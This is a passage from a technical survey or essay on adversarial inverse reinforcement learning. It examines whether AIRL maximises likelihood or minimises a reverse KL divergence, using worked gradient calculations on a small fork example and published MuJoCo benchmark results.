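They prove three results about it:

- The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of Z.
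- At that value, the gradient of the discriminator's loss equals the gradient of the estimated likelihood loss, with the importance weights held constant.
- The generator's loss is the sampler's objective from guided cost learning, plus the constant log Z.

The second result concerns the estimated likelihood, in which p_θ is used in place of the expert's density, so the weights are exactly right only when the model already fits the expert. Even so, with a flexible enough reward, the discriminator is optimal when exp R_θ(τ)/Z equals the expert's trajectory distribution, whatever q is, and the likelihood is then at its maximum too. In the fork, a fully trained trajectory discriminator therefore learns a reward whose soft-optimal policy picks a with probability 0.75, as the expert does, even if the sampler picks it half the time.

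Finn and colleagues also point out that the algorithm's two halves use opposite KL directions. The reward model minimises the forward KL from the demonstrations, while the policy minimises the reverse KL to the reward model's distribution. So even a method that does maximise likelihood produces mode-seeking behaviour if the reward network is more flexible than the policy.

When Fu and colleagues ran the trajectory version with the same number of samples as AIRL, it scored far below AIRL, averaging 461 on the simulated ant and −671 on the two-legged runner. They found that a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor training signal. AIRL classifies single state-action pairs to avoid this problem.

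### From trajectories to state-action pairs

The appendix in which Fu and colleagues justify AIRL follows the trajectory proof closely. It omits the discount factor for simplicity. In the notation used here, the argument runs as follows:

1. The likelihood gradient at each time step is the expert's average of ∇r_θ minus the average under the model p_θ.
2. Samples from p_θ are hard to get, so draw them from a mixture μ, half from the policy π and half from an estimate of the expert's behaviour. Weight each pair by p_θ(s,a)/μ(s,a).
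3. Train π to reduce KL(π || p_θ) over trajectories, which means maximising r_θ plus entropy.
4. Differentiate the discriminator's objective. The result is E_E[∇f_θ] minus an average over the mixture μ of ∇f_θ with weight exp f_θ / (½ exp f_θ + ½ π).
5. Multiply the top and bottom of this weight by ρ_π(s), the policy's state distribution. The top becomes p̂(s,a) = ρ_π(s) exp f_θ(s,a), and the bottom becomes μ̂(s,a) = ½ p̂(s,a) + ½ ρ_π(s,a).
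6. Identify p̂/μ̂ with the importance weight p_θ/μ from step 2. The authors state that the two match "when π maximizes the policy objective".

Step 1 limits the argument to deterministic environments. When transitions are random, the appendix multiplies exp R_θ(τ) by the transition probabilities, and the result is not the trajectory distribution of a soft-optimal policy. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble earns 1 or −100 with equal probability. The formula gives the safe outcome a weight of 1, the win ½e ≈ 1.36 and the loss practically 0. It therefore predicts that the agent gambles 58 per cent of the time and almost always wins, which no policy can achieve because the gamble wins only half the time. The gamble's expected reward is −49.5, so the soft-optimal policy practically never takes it. This is the bias towards uncertain outcomes described earlier, which causal entropy avoids.

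In deterministic environments, the argument is sound up to step 4. Step 5 is algebraically valid because it leaves the ratio unchanged, but it introduces the state distribution of the current policy, whereas step 2 uses that of the soft-optimal policy. Step 6 then requires both the numerator and the denominator of the weight to be correct.

In the numerator, p̂ must equal p_θ. If π maximises the policy objective, then π is soft-optimal for f_θ and the two state distributions agree. But π is then the exponential of the soft advantage of f_θ, whereas p̂ contains the exponential of f_θ itself. The two exponentials are equal only if f_θ is its own soft advantage, which means f_θ = log π.

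The gap matters in the fork. Let f_θ be zero everywhere. The soft-optimal policy then picks a and b equally often, as the learner does, so the condition in step 6 holds. But p̂ is 1/3 for both actions at s0, while the policy's true probability for each is 1/6. The discriminator outputs 2/3 for both actions, and its gradient for f(s0,a) is −0.028, while the likelihood gradient is +0.083. The discriminator's gradient has the wrong sign because it mostly lowers the general level of f at s0, which has no effect on behaviour there. A small step along the discriminator's full gradient would still raise the likelihood here.

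The denominator, μ̂, must equal the true mixture ½ρ_E + ½ρ_π, which requires ρ_π(s) exp f_θ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a). This holds exactly when the discriminator is optimal, f_θ = f\*.

An exact match therefore requires f_θ to equal both log π and f\*. Since f\* is log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π(s,a), this is possible only if ρ_E(s,a) = ρ_π(s,a), which means the policy has already matched the expert.

### The objections and how far they reach

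Ni and colleagues equate the two sets of importance weights and find that this requires exp f_θ, the current policy, the soft-optimal policy and the estimate of the expert's behaviour to coincide, which happens only at the global optimum. They conclude that AIRL is not equivalent to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and is "possibly optimizing a biased objective". They extend this conclusion to the trajectory version.

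Arenz and Neumann make the same point about the denominator and add that an optimal policy is not enough to correct the numerator. They argue that the two gradients coincide only after convergence, and only if the policy can match the demonstrations perfectly. They call the connection between AIRL and maximum-likelihood learning "rather weak", because the gradients coinciding at convergence does not prove that AIRL converges.

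Both criticisms of the proof are correct, but they concern only whether the two gradients are equal, and an unequal gradient can still be useful. For example, Ni and colleagues bias the gradient of their own method by mixing expert trajectories into the learner's, because the exact gradient gives little guidance when the two sets of trajectories are far apart. It is more useful to ask how the discriminator's gradient differs from the likelihood gradient, and whether the difference changes the gradient's direction.

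Sorting the terms from step 4 by the source of the samples gives a simpler formula for the discriminator's gradient:

E_E[(1 − D)∇f_θ] − E_π[D∇f_θ]

Suppose that f_θ = log π. Then D is ½ everywhere, and the gradient becomes

½ (E_E[∇f_θ] − E_π[∇f_θ])

Since π is soft-optimal for the reward log π, the policy that supplied the samples is also the soft-optimal policy for f_θ, and the expression is exactly half the likelihood gradient. The factor of ½ changes the step size but not the direction. This argument does not require π to resemble the expert.

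This result is compatible with the objections. When f_θ = log π, the importance weight has the correct numerator but the wrong denominator, so every weight equals 1. The second average is then over the whole mixture, and the expert's half of the mixture cancels half of the first average. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction even before they reach zero, although they are equal only when both are zero, as Arenz and Neumann found.

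Away from log π, we can split the discriminator's gradient into two parts:

½ (E_E[∇f_θ] − E_π[∇f_θ]) + 2E_μ[(½ − D)∇f_θ]

The first part of the discriminator's gradient compares the expert with the policy that supplied the samples. If f_θ is a table of values, this part stays constant while the discriminator trains. The second part pulls f_θ back towards log π, more strongly the further f_θ moves away, and training stops at f\*, where the two parts cancel. In the likelihood gradient, by contrast, the second average is taken under the soft-optimal policy for the current f_θ, so it changes whenever f_θ does. The discriminator's gradient does not account for this change, so it can keep raising the reward for an action even after the soft-optimal policy takes that action more often than the expert does.

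### The two gradients in the fork example

In the fork, f_θ starts at log π, and the discriminator is trained to its optimum while the learner continues to pick a with probability 1/2. The table shows f_θ along the straight line from log π to f\*. Real training would take a slightly different path between the same two points.

| Learned function | Soft-optimal probability of a | Discriminator gradient for f(A) | Likelihood gradient for A's reward |
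|---|---|---|---|
| log π | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| One third of the way | 0.750 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Two thirds of the way | 0.900 | 0.027 | −0.100 |
| f\* | 0.964 | 0 | −0.143 |

In the first row, the discriminator gradient is half the likelihood gradient. A third of the way along, the soft-optimal policy matches the expert and the likelihood is at its maximum, but the discriminator still raises the value of A. Two thirds of the way along, the gradients have opposite signs for all four state-action pairs.

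The last row follows from the values of f\* in the previous section. States A and B pay theirs at every step, so with γ = 2/3 the soft action values at s0 are

Q(s0,a) = log 0.75 + 2 log 1.5 = log 1.6875

Q(s0,b) = log 0.25 + 2 log 0.5 = log 0.0625

The ratio of 1.6875 to 0.0625 is 27, so the soft-optimal policy picks a with probability 27/28, or 0.964. The likelihood gradient for A's reward is (2/3)(0.75 − 0.964) = −0.143, while an optimally trained discriminator has zero gradient. The policy overshoots the expert's probability of 0.75 because of the double counting described earlier. The expert's odds of choosing a are 3 to 1, so matching them would take an advantage of log 3 at s0. The optimal f_θ contains that advantage once at s0 and twice more in the discounted future, for a total of log 27.

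The fit to the demonstrations is worse as a result. The forward KL over trajectories from the expert to the soft-optimal policy is 0.131 when f_θ = log π and 0.298 when f_θ = f\*. A reward of zero everywhere, which makes the two actions at s0 equally likely, fits these demonstrations better than the reward from a fully trained discriminator.

The state ratio in f\* causes this error. The error does not occur in problems with only one state or in the trajectory version, so it is specific to AIRL's move from trajectories to state-action pairs.

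### Where the procedure comes to rest

If AIRL settles, it does settle on the maximum-likelihood solution. Suppose the discriminator is optimal for the policy and the policy is soft-optimal for f_θ. The first condition makes the logit equal to the log density ratio, and the second makes it equal to a difference of soft values:

log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')]

We can average both sides over the expert's pairs, and then over the policy's pairs. The right-hand side comes to (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] both times, because the values cancel along any trajectory except at the start. The left-hand side averages to the forward KL over the expert's pairs and to minus the reverse KL over the policy's pairs, so these two quantities are equal. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, both must be zero, and the policy matches the expert exactly.

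Arenz and Neumann observe that AIRL and maximum likelihood share this stationary point. The averaging argument shows that AIRL has no other stationary point if f_θ is unrestricted and the expert and the policy visit the same state-action pairs. It doesn't show that training reaches this point. In the fork, a full round of training moves the policy from one side of the expert to the other.

AIRL could be modified to perform gradient ascent on the likelihood. Each round would take a single small discriminator step from f_θ = log π, solve for the soft-optimal policy, and reset f_θ to the log of that policy. The reset is a form of shaping, so it leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, and each discriminator step then follows half the likelihood gradient. The final version of AIRL could come close to this in a deterministic environment, because its learned shaping term could turn the reward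 estimate into that reward's soft advantage. But AIRL trains the shaping term and the reward estimate together on the classification loss, which does not keep the shaping term at the value this requires.

Later descriptions of AIRL are more cautious than the original. Gleave and Toyer still class it as an algorithm based on maximum causal entropy, but they present it as an approximation and assume deterministic environments for its key results.

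### Methods that optimise the likelihood directly

Maximum likelihood can also be written as an adversarial game. The reward is chosen to widen the gap between the expert's return and the policy's return, entropy included, and the policy is chosen to close it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the policy always plays its best response, the loss of this min-max game equals the negative log-likelihood times the temperature. With a finite set of demonstrations, the two losses also differ by a luck term, which is the difference between the value of the states the expert happened to reach and the value one would expect. This term averages to zero over many demonstrations and vanishes when transitions are deterministic. It also vanishes in random environments if every candidate reward is the log of a policy, since all soft values are then zero. AIRL differs from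 maximum likelihood because it replaces the difference in returns with a logistic classification loss on single state-action pairs.

Direct likelihood methods keep the difference in returns but save computation by not fully solving the control problem in each round. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues proposed a formulation that *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) describes as a new, likelihood-based approach. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting loop. Each round improves the policy once, then takes one step along the expert's average of ∇r_θ minus the policy's. The step sizes are proportional to N^(−σ), where N is the total number of rounds and σ is between 0 and 1. If each policy is computed exactly, the likelihood converges at a rate of order 1/N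 plus N^(−σ), and it reaches its best possible value when the reward is linear in its parameters. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* extends this work to overparameterised rewards, with a finite-time analysis and a result on global optimality.

Chen and colleagues object that a convergence rate still permits individual steps that make the fit worse. Their method, trust region reward optimisation, is designed to raise the likelihood at every step. It uses a surrogate objective that compares the expert with the old policy π̃, the one that was soft-optimal before the reward changed:

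surrogate = the expert's return under the new reward − the old policy's return under the new reward

At the old reward, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the likelihood. Elsewhere it overestimates the likelihood, because the old policy can't do better on a new reward than that reward's own soft-optimal policy. In the fork, the surrogate rises without limit as the reward for A increases, because the expert visits A more often than the old policy does. Chen and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on the true likelihood from the surrogate and the size of the change in reward. Any change in reward that raises this bound above the current likelihood must also raise the likelihood.

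AIRL's discriminator has the same problem, since it also compares the expert with samples from an old policy. Its classification loss keeps f_θ finite, but the stopping point depends on the density ratio, not the likelihood. In the fork, one complete discriminator update raised the forward KL from 0.131 to 0.298, so AIRL can't have the same guarantee of improvement.

The guarantee assumes that the algorithm computes the soft-optimal policy exactly, which is possible in a small table of states but only approximately so on a simulated robot. The practical version, called proximal inverse reward optimisation, adds a few reward updates to soft actor-critic, a standard entropy-regularised learning algorithm, and replaces the small steps the theory requires with adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues report that it matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on simulated robot tasks and on a task of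 modelling real animal behaviour, with more stable training.

An earlier comparison also favoured maximising likelihood directly. Ni and colleagues tested maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and AIRL on four simulated robots, with rewards that depended only on the state. They describe the likelihood method as a strong baseline, while AIRL did poorly even after extensive tuning. Part of the gap may come from the implementation, because they replaced AIRL's original policy optimiser with soft actor-critic. Fu and colleagues got much better results with the original optimiser, at least with 50 demonstrations and rewards that could depend on actions.

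## The view that it minimises the reverse KL divergence

Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse the policy rather than the learned reward, which is where the maximum-likelihood account starts. They conclude that a policy maximising log D − log(1 − D) reduces the reverse KL divergence between state-action distributions, and this has become the usual short description of AIRL. Ni and colleagues reject that description, and they are right that the learned function f_θ can't be a fixed reward, but this doesn't refute the claim about the policy. With an optimal discriminator, a small policy step follows the exact gradient of the reverse KL, although a large step can increase the divergence.

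### From a divergence to a reward

Ghasemipour and colleagues derive the result from a general method, f-MAX, which turns almost any f-divergence into an imitation algorithm. The method relies on a way of estimating divergences from samples that Nowozin and colleagues had already used to train GANs. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent lines, so

φ(u) = the maximum over t of [t·u − φ\*(t)]

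Here t is the slope of a line, and φ\*(t), called the convex conjugate of φ, fixes the line's height. Now set u to the density ratio ρ_E/ρ_π and average over the policy's pairs. In the first term the weight ρ_π cancels the denominator, which leaves an average over the expert's pairs:

D_φ(ρ_E || ρ_π) = the maximum over T of { E_E[T(s,a)] − E_π[φ\*(T(s,a))] }

The function T assigns a slope to each state-action pair. The best choice is φ'(ρ_E/ρ_π), the slope of φ at the true ratio, and any other choice gives a lower value. A partly trained network therefore underestimates the divergence, apart from sampling error.

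f-MAX alternates between training T to raise the expression in braces and training the policy to lower it. While T is fixed, the policy can affect only the second average, so its reward is φ\*(T).

For the reverse KL, φ(u) = −log u. Its conjugate is φ\*(t) = −1 − log(−t), and the best T is −ρ_π/ρ_E. Substituting one into the other gives the policy's reward:

φ\*(T) = log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π(s,a) − 1

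AIRL's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals log ρ_E − log ρ_π when the discriminator D is optimal. Ghasemipour and colleagues derive a reward for minimising the reverse KL that differs from this only by the constant 1, and they conclude that AIRL minimises the reverse KL.

The constant has no effect if every episode has the same total discounted length. It does matter if the agent can end an episode early, and so does the sign of the reward in general. With an optimal discriminator, the policy's average reward is minus the reverse KL, so it is never positive and the agent can gain by stopping early. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this effect caused AIRL's poor scores on two miniature Atari games, where they let episodes vary in length. *BRAXLINES* (Gu, Diaz and colleagues, 2021), a software toolkit for generating simulated behaviour, adds a positive constant to keep the rewards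 almost always above zero.

### Two players with different objectives

In f-MAX, T maximises and the policy minimises the same expression, which measures the reverse KL. AIRL replaces T with a classifier trained on the logistic loss, whose optimal value measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The classifier and the policy therefore optimise different functions.

GAIL doesn't have this mismatch. Apart from the optional entropy term, its classifier maximises

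E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)]

and its policy minimises the same expression, through the second term. AIRL's policy minimises E_π[log(1 − D)] − E_π[log D]. The extra term averages log D over the policy's pairs, whereas the classifier's objective averages log D over the expert's pairs only. No single expression describes what both players are doing.

The mismatch is harmless as long as the classifier is optimal. The classifier estimates a density ratio, and when that estimate is exact, the divergence that the policy reduces depends only on the reward computed from the ratio. A different loss with the same optimum would work equally well.

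Ke and colleagues built an algorithm of this kind in the same year, independently of f-MAX. Their discriminator has an unrestricted output V(s,a) and maximises the reverse KL's own variational objective, which is, up to a constant,

−E_E[exp(−V)] − E_π[V]

Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(−V) = ρ_π/ρ_E, so the optimal V is log ρ_E − log ρ_π, the same as AIRL's optimal logit. The policy's reward is V. Here both players do share one objective, but the loss is harder to estimate from samples. As V falls far below its optimum on an expert pair, the penalty grows exponentially, while a classifier's grows only linearly. Ke and colleagues warn that estimating the reverse KL this way may take exponentially many samples.

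The classifier also has a drawback, because its errors can make the estimated divergence too high or too low, whereas an imperfect T always underestimates it. If every logit in the fork were twice its correct value, the reverse KL estimate from the policy's average reward would be 0.288 instead of 0.144.

### The objection that the reward depends on the policy

Ni and colleagues begin their objection by noting that f-MAX and AIRL use different discriminators. Ghasemipour and colleagues call their reverse KL method "AIRL", but its discriminator is an ordinary network with two hidden layers and no log π(a|s) term. Ni and colleagues rename this plain-discriminator variant f-MAX-RKL and keep the name AIRL for the published algorithm.

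They argue that because a fully trained f_θ changes with the current policy, as described earlier, it can't be a stationary reward, meaning one that would still produce the expert's behaviour if someone trained a new policy on it from scratch. From this they conclude that AIRL does not optimise the reverse KL between state-action distributions.

The point about the reward is correct. Anyone who stops training early and keeps f_θ has a reward fitted to one particular policy.

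But the conclusion about the policy doesn't follow, because the policy trains on f_θ − log π, not on f_θ alone. With an optimal discriminator, this difference is the log density ratio, as in the plain variant. That ratio also changes with the policy. Ni and colleagues still accept that f-MAX-RKL minimises the reverse KL, so a changing reward can't rule out that AIRL does too.

To reduce a divergence, an adversarial method generally needs a reward that changes with the policy. Once the policy visits a state-action pair more often than the expert does, the reward for that pair should fall. This dependence on the policy makes f_θ unsuitable for reuse, but it is also part of what makes f_θ useful during training. The objection is a good reason not to call f_θ the expert's reward, but determining whether the policy reduces the reverse KL requires comparing gradients.

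### What a single policy step does

Let π̃ be the old policy, whose samples trained the discriminator, and let π be the new policy that results from the update. Suppose that the discriminator is optimal and unrestricted. Its logit is then

ℓ(s,a) = log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π̃(s,a)

Adding and subtracting log ρ_π̃ in the definition of the new policy's reverse KL gives

KL(ρ_π || ρ_E) = −E_π[ℓ] + KL(ρ_π || ρ_π̃)

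The first term on the right is minus the new policy's average reward, with the reward held fixed at the values the discriminator learned. The second term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It can't be negative and is zero when π = π̃, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero. For an infinitesimal step, the reverse KL therefore falls at exactly the rate the average reward rises.

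This covers the plain-discriminator variant. In AIRL the reward contains log π(a|s), which can change during the update. If log π is live in this sense, the new policy's average reward is

E_π[ℓ] − the average, over s drawn from ρ_π, of KL(π(·|s) || π̃(·|s))

The extra term is another KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero at π = π̃, so its gradient there is also zero. The first infinitesimal step therefore follows the exact gradient of the reverse KL, whether log π is held fixed or allowed to vary.

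The result requires the discriminator to be optimal for the current policy at every step, and the two distributions to cover the same state-action pairs so that their ratio stays finite. It doesn't require the policy to be close to the expert. One can check the result with the exact gradient for any f-divergence that Ni and colleagues use in their main theorem. They derive it for state distributions, but the step needed here works the same way for state-action pairs.

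In the fork, p is the learner's probability of choosing a, and the expert's is 0.75. The reverse KL between state-action distributions reduces to

p log(p/0.75) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.25)

At p = 0.5, the three rates of change with respect to p are:

- Minus the reverse KL rises at log(0.75/0.5) − log(0.25/0.5) = log 3, or 1.099.
- The frozen reward averages 0.405p − 0.693(1 − p), which rises at 0.405 + 0.693 = 1.099.
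- The live reward also rises at 1.099. One third of this comes from the choice at s0 and two thirds from the time spent in A and B.

The three agree at p = 0.5 and then separate. The frozen reward is a straight line in p, so maximising it fully gives p = 1, a policy that always chooses a. The reverse KL falls from 0.144 to zero at p = 0.75, then rises to 0.144 again at p ≈ 0.95 and to 0.288 at p = 1, twice its starting value. The identity above accounts for this final value. The average reward of 0.405 contributes −0.405, and moving from p = 0.5 to p = 1 adds a KL of 0.693 between the new and old policies.

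Optimisers that limit the size of each update, such as the TRPO used in Fu and colleagues' robot experiments, keep the policy closer to the region where the gradients agree. Large updates overshoot less in the fork example if log π is allowed to change with the policy during the update, but they then maximise a different quantity, which Arenz and Neumann analyse as a bound.

### Rewards for the other divergences

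The same reasoning gives the right reward for any f-divergence. If u is the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π at a state-action pair, a small increase in ρ_π at that pair changes the divergence at the rate φ(u) − uφ'(u). The reward for reducing the divergence is therefore uφ'(u) − φ(u), up to an additive constant. f-MAX's reward, φ\*(T), equals this expression when T is optimal.

The table gives four rewards as functions of the log ratio ℓ = log u. The last is from FAIRL, Ghasemipour and colleagues' forward KL variant of AIRL.

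| Reward | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = −1 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 | Gradient it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ (AIRL) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Reverse KL |
| log(1 + exp ℓ) (GAIL) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 2.13 | Twice Jensen-Shannon |
| exp ℓ | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | Forward KL |
| −ℓ exp ℓ (FAIRL) | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0 | −2.72 | −14.78 | No f-divergence |

AIRL's reward separates bad state-action pairs from very bad ones, but GAIL's barely does. The forward KL's reward is also nearly flat for such pairs, but it grows exponentially for pairs that the policy visits too rarely, which fits the forward KL's mode-covering behaviour.

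Descriptions of GAIL's reward conflict because "GAIL" refers to two different rewards. Ghasemipour and colleagues use log D, and say it only discourages the policy from visiting pairs more often than the expert does. Chirra and colleagues use −log(1 − D), which matches Ho and Ermon's objective, and say it does the opposite. They list log D as a separate heuristic that belongs to an unnamed f-divergence. AIRL's reward is the sum of log D and −log(1 − D), so the unnamed divergence, whose gradient log D follows, is the reverse KL minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

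Ghasemipour and colleagues exclude the forward KL from f-MAX because its reward is the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π, whose average over the policy's own pairs is always 1. They conclude that there is "no signal to train the policy". But the reward is fixed during an update, so the average can change. Their conclusion would hold if the reward were recalculated instantly as the policy changed. In the fork, the ratio is 1.5 for action a and state A, and 0.5 for action b and state B. The average rises from 1 to 1.25 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Its slope is 1, equal to the rate at which the forward KL falls at p = 0.5. In an appendix, Chirra and colleagues derive the same ratio as the forward KL's reward, and separately derive FAIRL's reward.

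FAIRL instead uses the reward −ℓ exp ℓ, chosen so that its average over the policy's pairs equals minus the forward KL. This average has the correct value at the current policy but the wrong slope. In the fork, when the policy chooses a and b equally often, FAIRL's reward is −0.608 for a and A, and 0.347 for b and B. The policy would therefore learn to choose a less often, although the expert chooses it three times in four. If p starts above 0.75, the signs reverse and the reward pushes p higher. With an optimal discriminator and small steps, FAIRL therefore moves away from the expert in this example, whichever side it starts on.

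Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that the reward is highest where the expert visits a pair somewhat less often than the policy does, and very negative where the expert visits it more often. They interpret this as covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. The gradient calculation doesn't support that interpretation when the policy is near the expert, but it does allow for progress when the policy is far away, because the reward rises with ℓ while ℓ is below −1.

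AIRL avoids the problem because, for the reverse KL, a reward with the right average and a reward with the right gradient differ only by a constant. The first is −φ(u) and the second is uφ'(u) − φ(u). Their difference, uφ'(u), is constant only if φ is a multiple of −log u, up to terms that don't affect the divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues substituted the optimal discriminator into the policy's objective and identified the resulting divergence, a method that is therefore safe for the reverse KL but not in general.

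### Does the direction of the KL matter in practice?

Ghasemipour and colleagues wanted to know why adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Behavioural cloning differs from AIRL in that it uses a forward KL and matches only the expert's actions in the expert's states, without training the policy to reach those states. They designed FAIRL, which uses the forward KL but still matches states, to separate these two possible explanations.

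They tested the three methods on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations. They kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration. The table gives average returns over three random seeds when the policy takes its most likely action:

| Demonstrations | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Behavioural cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
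| 4 | "AIRL" (plain discriminator) | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| 4 | FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| 16 | Behavioural cloning | 641 | 258 | 656 | 2,543 |
| 16 | "AIRL" (plain discriminator) | 8,132 | 5,811 | 4,499 | 3,417 |
| 16 | FAIRL | 8,275 | 6,267 | 4,824 | 3,429 |
| 32 | Behavioural cloning | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| 32 | "AIRL" (plain discriminator) | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
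| 32 | FAIRL | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |

Both adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning by a wide margin, and the gap between them was much smaller. When the policies sampled their actions at random instead, FAIRL scored higher than "AIRL" in all twelve comparisons. On Hopper with 32 demonstrations, for example, it averaged 3,415 against 2,524. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that the gain over behavioural cloning comes from matching the expert's states, not from the direction of the KL divergence.

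A comparison with DAgger also supports them. In DAgger, the expert labels the states the learner reaches, which corrects the mismatch in states without an adversary. It scored 8,418, 6,978, 4,874 and 3,460 on the four robots, close to or above the adversarial methods.

The evidence on KL direction is weaker. Since FAIRL's reward doesn't follow the forward KL's gradient, the experiment doesn't cleanly compare the two directions. The algorithms also departed from the theory by limiting logits to between −10 and 10, penalising steep discriminators, and training policies with soft actor-critic, which adds its own entropy bonus. With that bonus, the "AIRL" policy minimised the reverse KL minus a multiple of the policy's entropy. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tuned each method separately and report that, with enough tuning, either could outperform the other.

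*f-IRL*, the method that Ni and colleagues propose, gives a cleaner comparison, because it adjusts the reward using a gradient derived for whichever divergence the user picks. It matches state distributions only. With one expert trajectory, its policies achieved these fractions of the expert's return:

| Divergence | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
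| Reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Behavioural cloning scored zero on all four. The choice of divergence made little difference except on Ant, and even there the scores were nearly equal with four trajectories, at 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81. These results came from three seeds and a version of the gradient biased towards the expert's trajectories, but they support the same conclusion about matching states.

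FAIRL's good results were not repeated in a later test by Chirra and colleagues, where it did poorly both on simulated robots and on the miniature Atari games. They compared the rewards over 16 seeds, with ten demonstrations per task and identical settings for every method. They attribute FAIRL's poor results to the exponential fall in its reward when the log ratio is positive. The reward also has the wrong slope between −1 and 0, where it falls as the policy's pairs become more typical of the expert, and this may have contributed. A large share of log ratios lay in this range when Chirra and colleagues trained two other methods on one of the games. Tuning may also explain part of the difference, because Ghasemipour and colleagues searched reward scales of 64 to 256 for FAIRL and only 2 to 16 for "AIRL".

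The main theoretical argument for the reverse KL concerns experts that behave in several distinct ways. None of these robot experiments tests it, because the experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning and typically had one way of moving. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that their results neither support nor refute the idea that mode-seeking helps.

In Ke and colleagues' framework, behavioural cloning minimises the forward KL over trajectories, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and DAgger minimises an upper bound on the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. They compared divergences on small problems, computing them exactly for every available policy. In one test, the expert chose between two good actions with equal probability and never took a third. The learner could commit to either good action or use a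 random policy that mixed all three. In another, the expert went around either side of the undesirable centre of a three-by-three grid. The reverse KL selected a policy that committed to one of the expert's options, while the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon selected policies in between the expert's options, though the Jensen-Shannon result depended on how random the policies were.

They also compared their reverse KL algorithm with GAIL on six simulated robots. The reverse KL version reached higher returns on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the two were similar on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. Both algorithms had been getting stuck, so Ke and colleagues mixed some of the true task reward into training, with a weight of 0.2. An imitation learner wouldn't normally have that reward, and the experts again showed only one way of behaving, so this is weak evidence for the reverse KL.

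### How later work repeats the claim

Much of the later literature states the equivalence without its conditions. Gu and colleagues list AIRL under the reverse KL and GAIL under Jensen-Shannon. Their discriminator is a plain classifier that compares only states, setting those the policy visits against a target distribution, which a user can specify by hand. Ghasemipour and colleagues had already used f-MAX in this way, for instance to make a simulated arm trace a wave on the surface of an imaginary cylinder. Such a task has no expert, and the method recovers no reward, so the name "AIRL" here refers only to the reward formula log D − log(1 − D).

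In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) write out the structured discriminator, which includes π(a|s), and then cite Ghasemipour and colleagues for the claim that AIRL minimises the reverse KL between state-action distributions. Ghasemipour and colleagues' derivation requires only an optimal discriminator, so it extends to the structured version for small policy steps, but not for a policy update that runs to completion while log π changes.

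With the reward fixed at log π_E, maximising reward plus entropy minimises the reverse KL over trajectories, as the first section showed. Jeon and colleagues extend that result to other kinds of entropy, with a different divergence for each. So if AIRL has converged and the environment is unchanged, a new policy trained on AIRL's final reward minimises a reverse KL, but over trajectories instead of state-action pairs.

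Other works state the claim briefly, in a line or a table entry. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) states that the reverse KL leads to AIRL. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) cites Fu and colleagues as earlier work on the reverse KL, although they justified their algorithm by maximum likelihood, which corresponds to the forward KL. Murphy follows Ghasemipour and colleagues in presenting AIRL as the general method with one choice of φ.

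The description was still standard in 2025 and 2026. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) pairs AIRL with −log u and the reverse KL, and FAIRL with u log u and the forward KL. Chirra and colleagues give the same pairings and add that the discriminator must be optimal in each round, but they treat AIRL as a plain classifier with a particular reward. *DriveMLP* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, says only that AIRL optimises a divergence between the states that the policy and the expert visit. That wording avoids specifying the direction of the divergence but omits the actions, which AIRL's discriminator also compares.

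## The view that it repeatedly optimises a bound on the reverse KL divergence

The gradient argument applies only to small policy steps. Arenz and Neumann make the stronger claim that AIRL's policy update raises a lower bound on the negative reverse KL. Any update that improves the policy's objective, however large, would then bring the policy closer to the expert. A direct calculation shows that this bound fails whenever the update changes how often the policy visits each state. In the fork example, full policy updates move the learner's odds further from the expert's every round. A heavier penalty on policy changes restores the bound, but it also forces the policy to take small steps, which the bound was meant to make unnecessary.

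### A policy update that penalises change

Arenz and Neumann build their account on the live log π(a|s) in AIRL's reward. If the discriminator is optimal for the old policy π̃, with logit ℓ, then f\* is ℓ + log π̃, and maximising f\* plus entropy means maximising the live average reward from the previous section:

J(π) = E_π[ℓ] − the average, over s drawn from ρ_π, of KL(π(·|s) || π̃(·|s))

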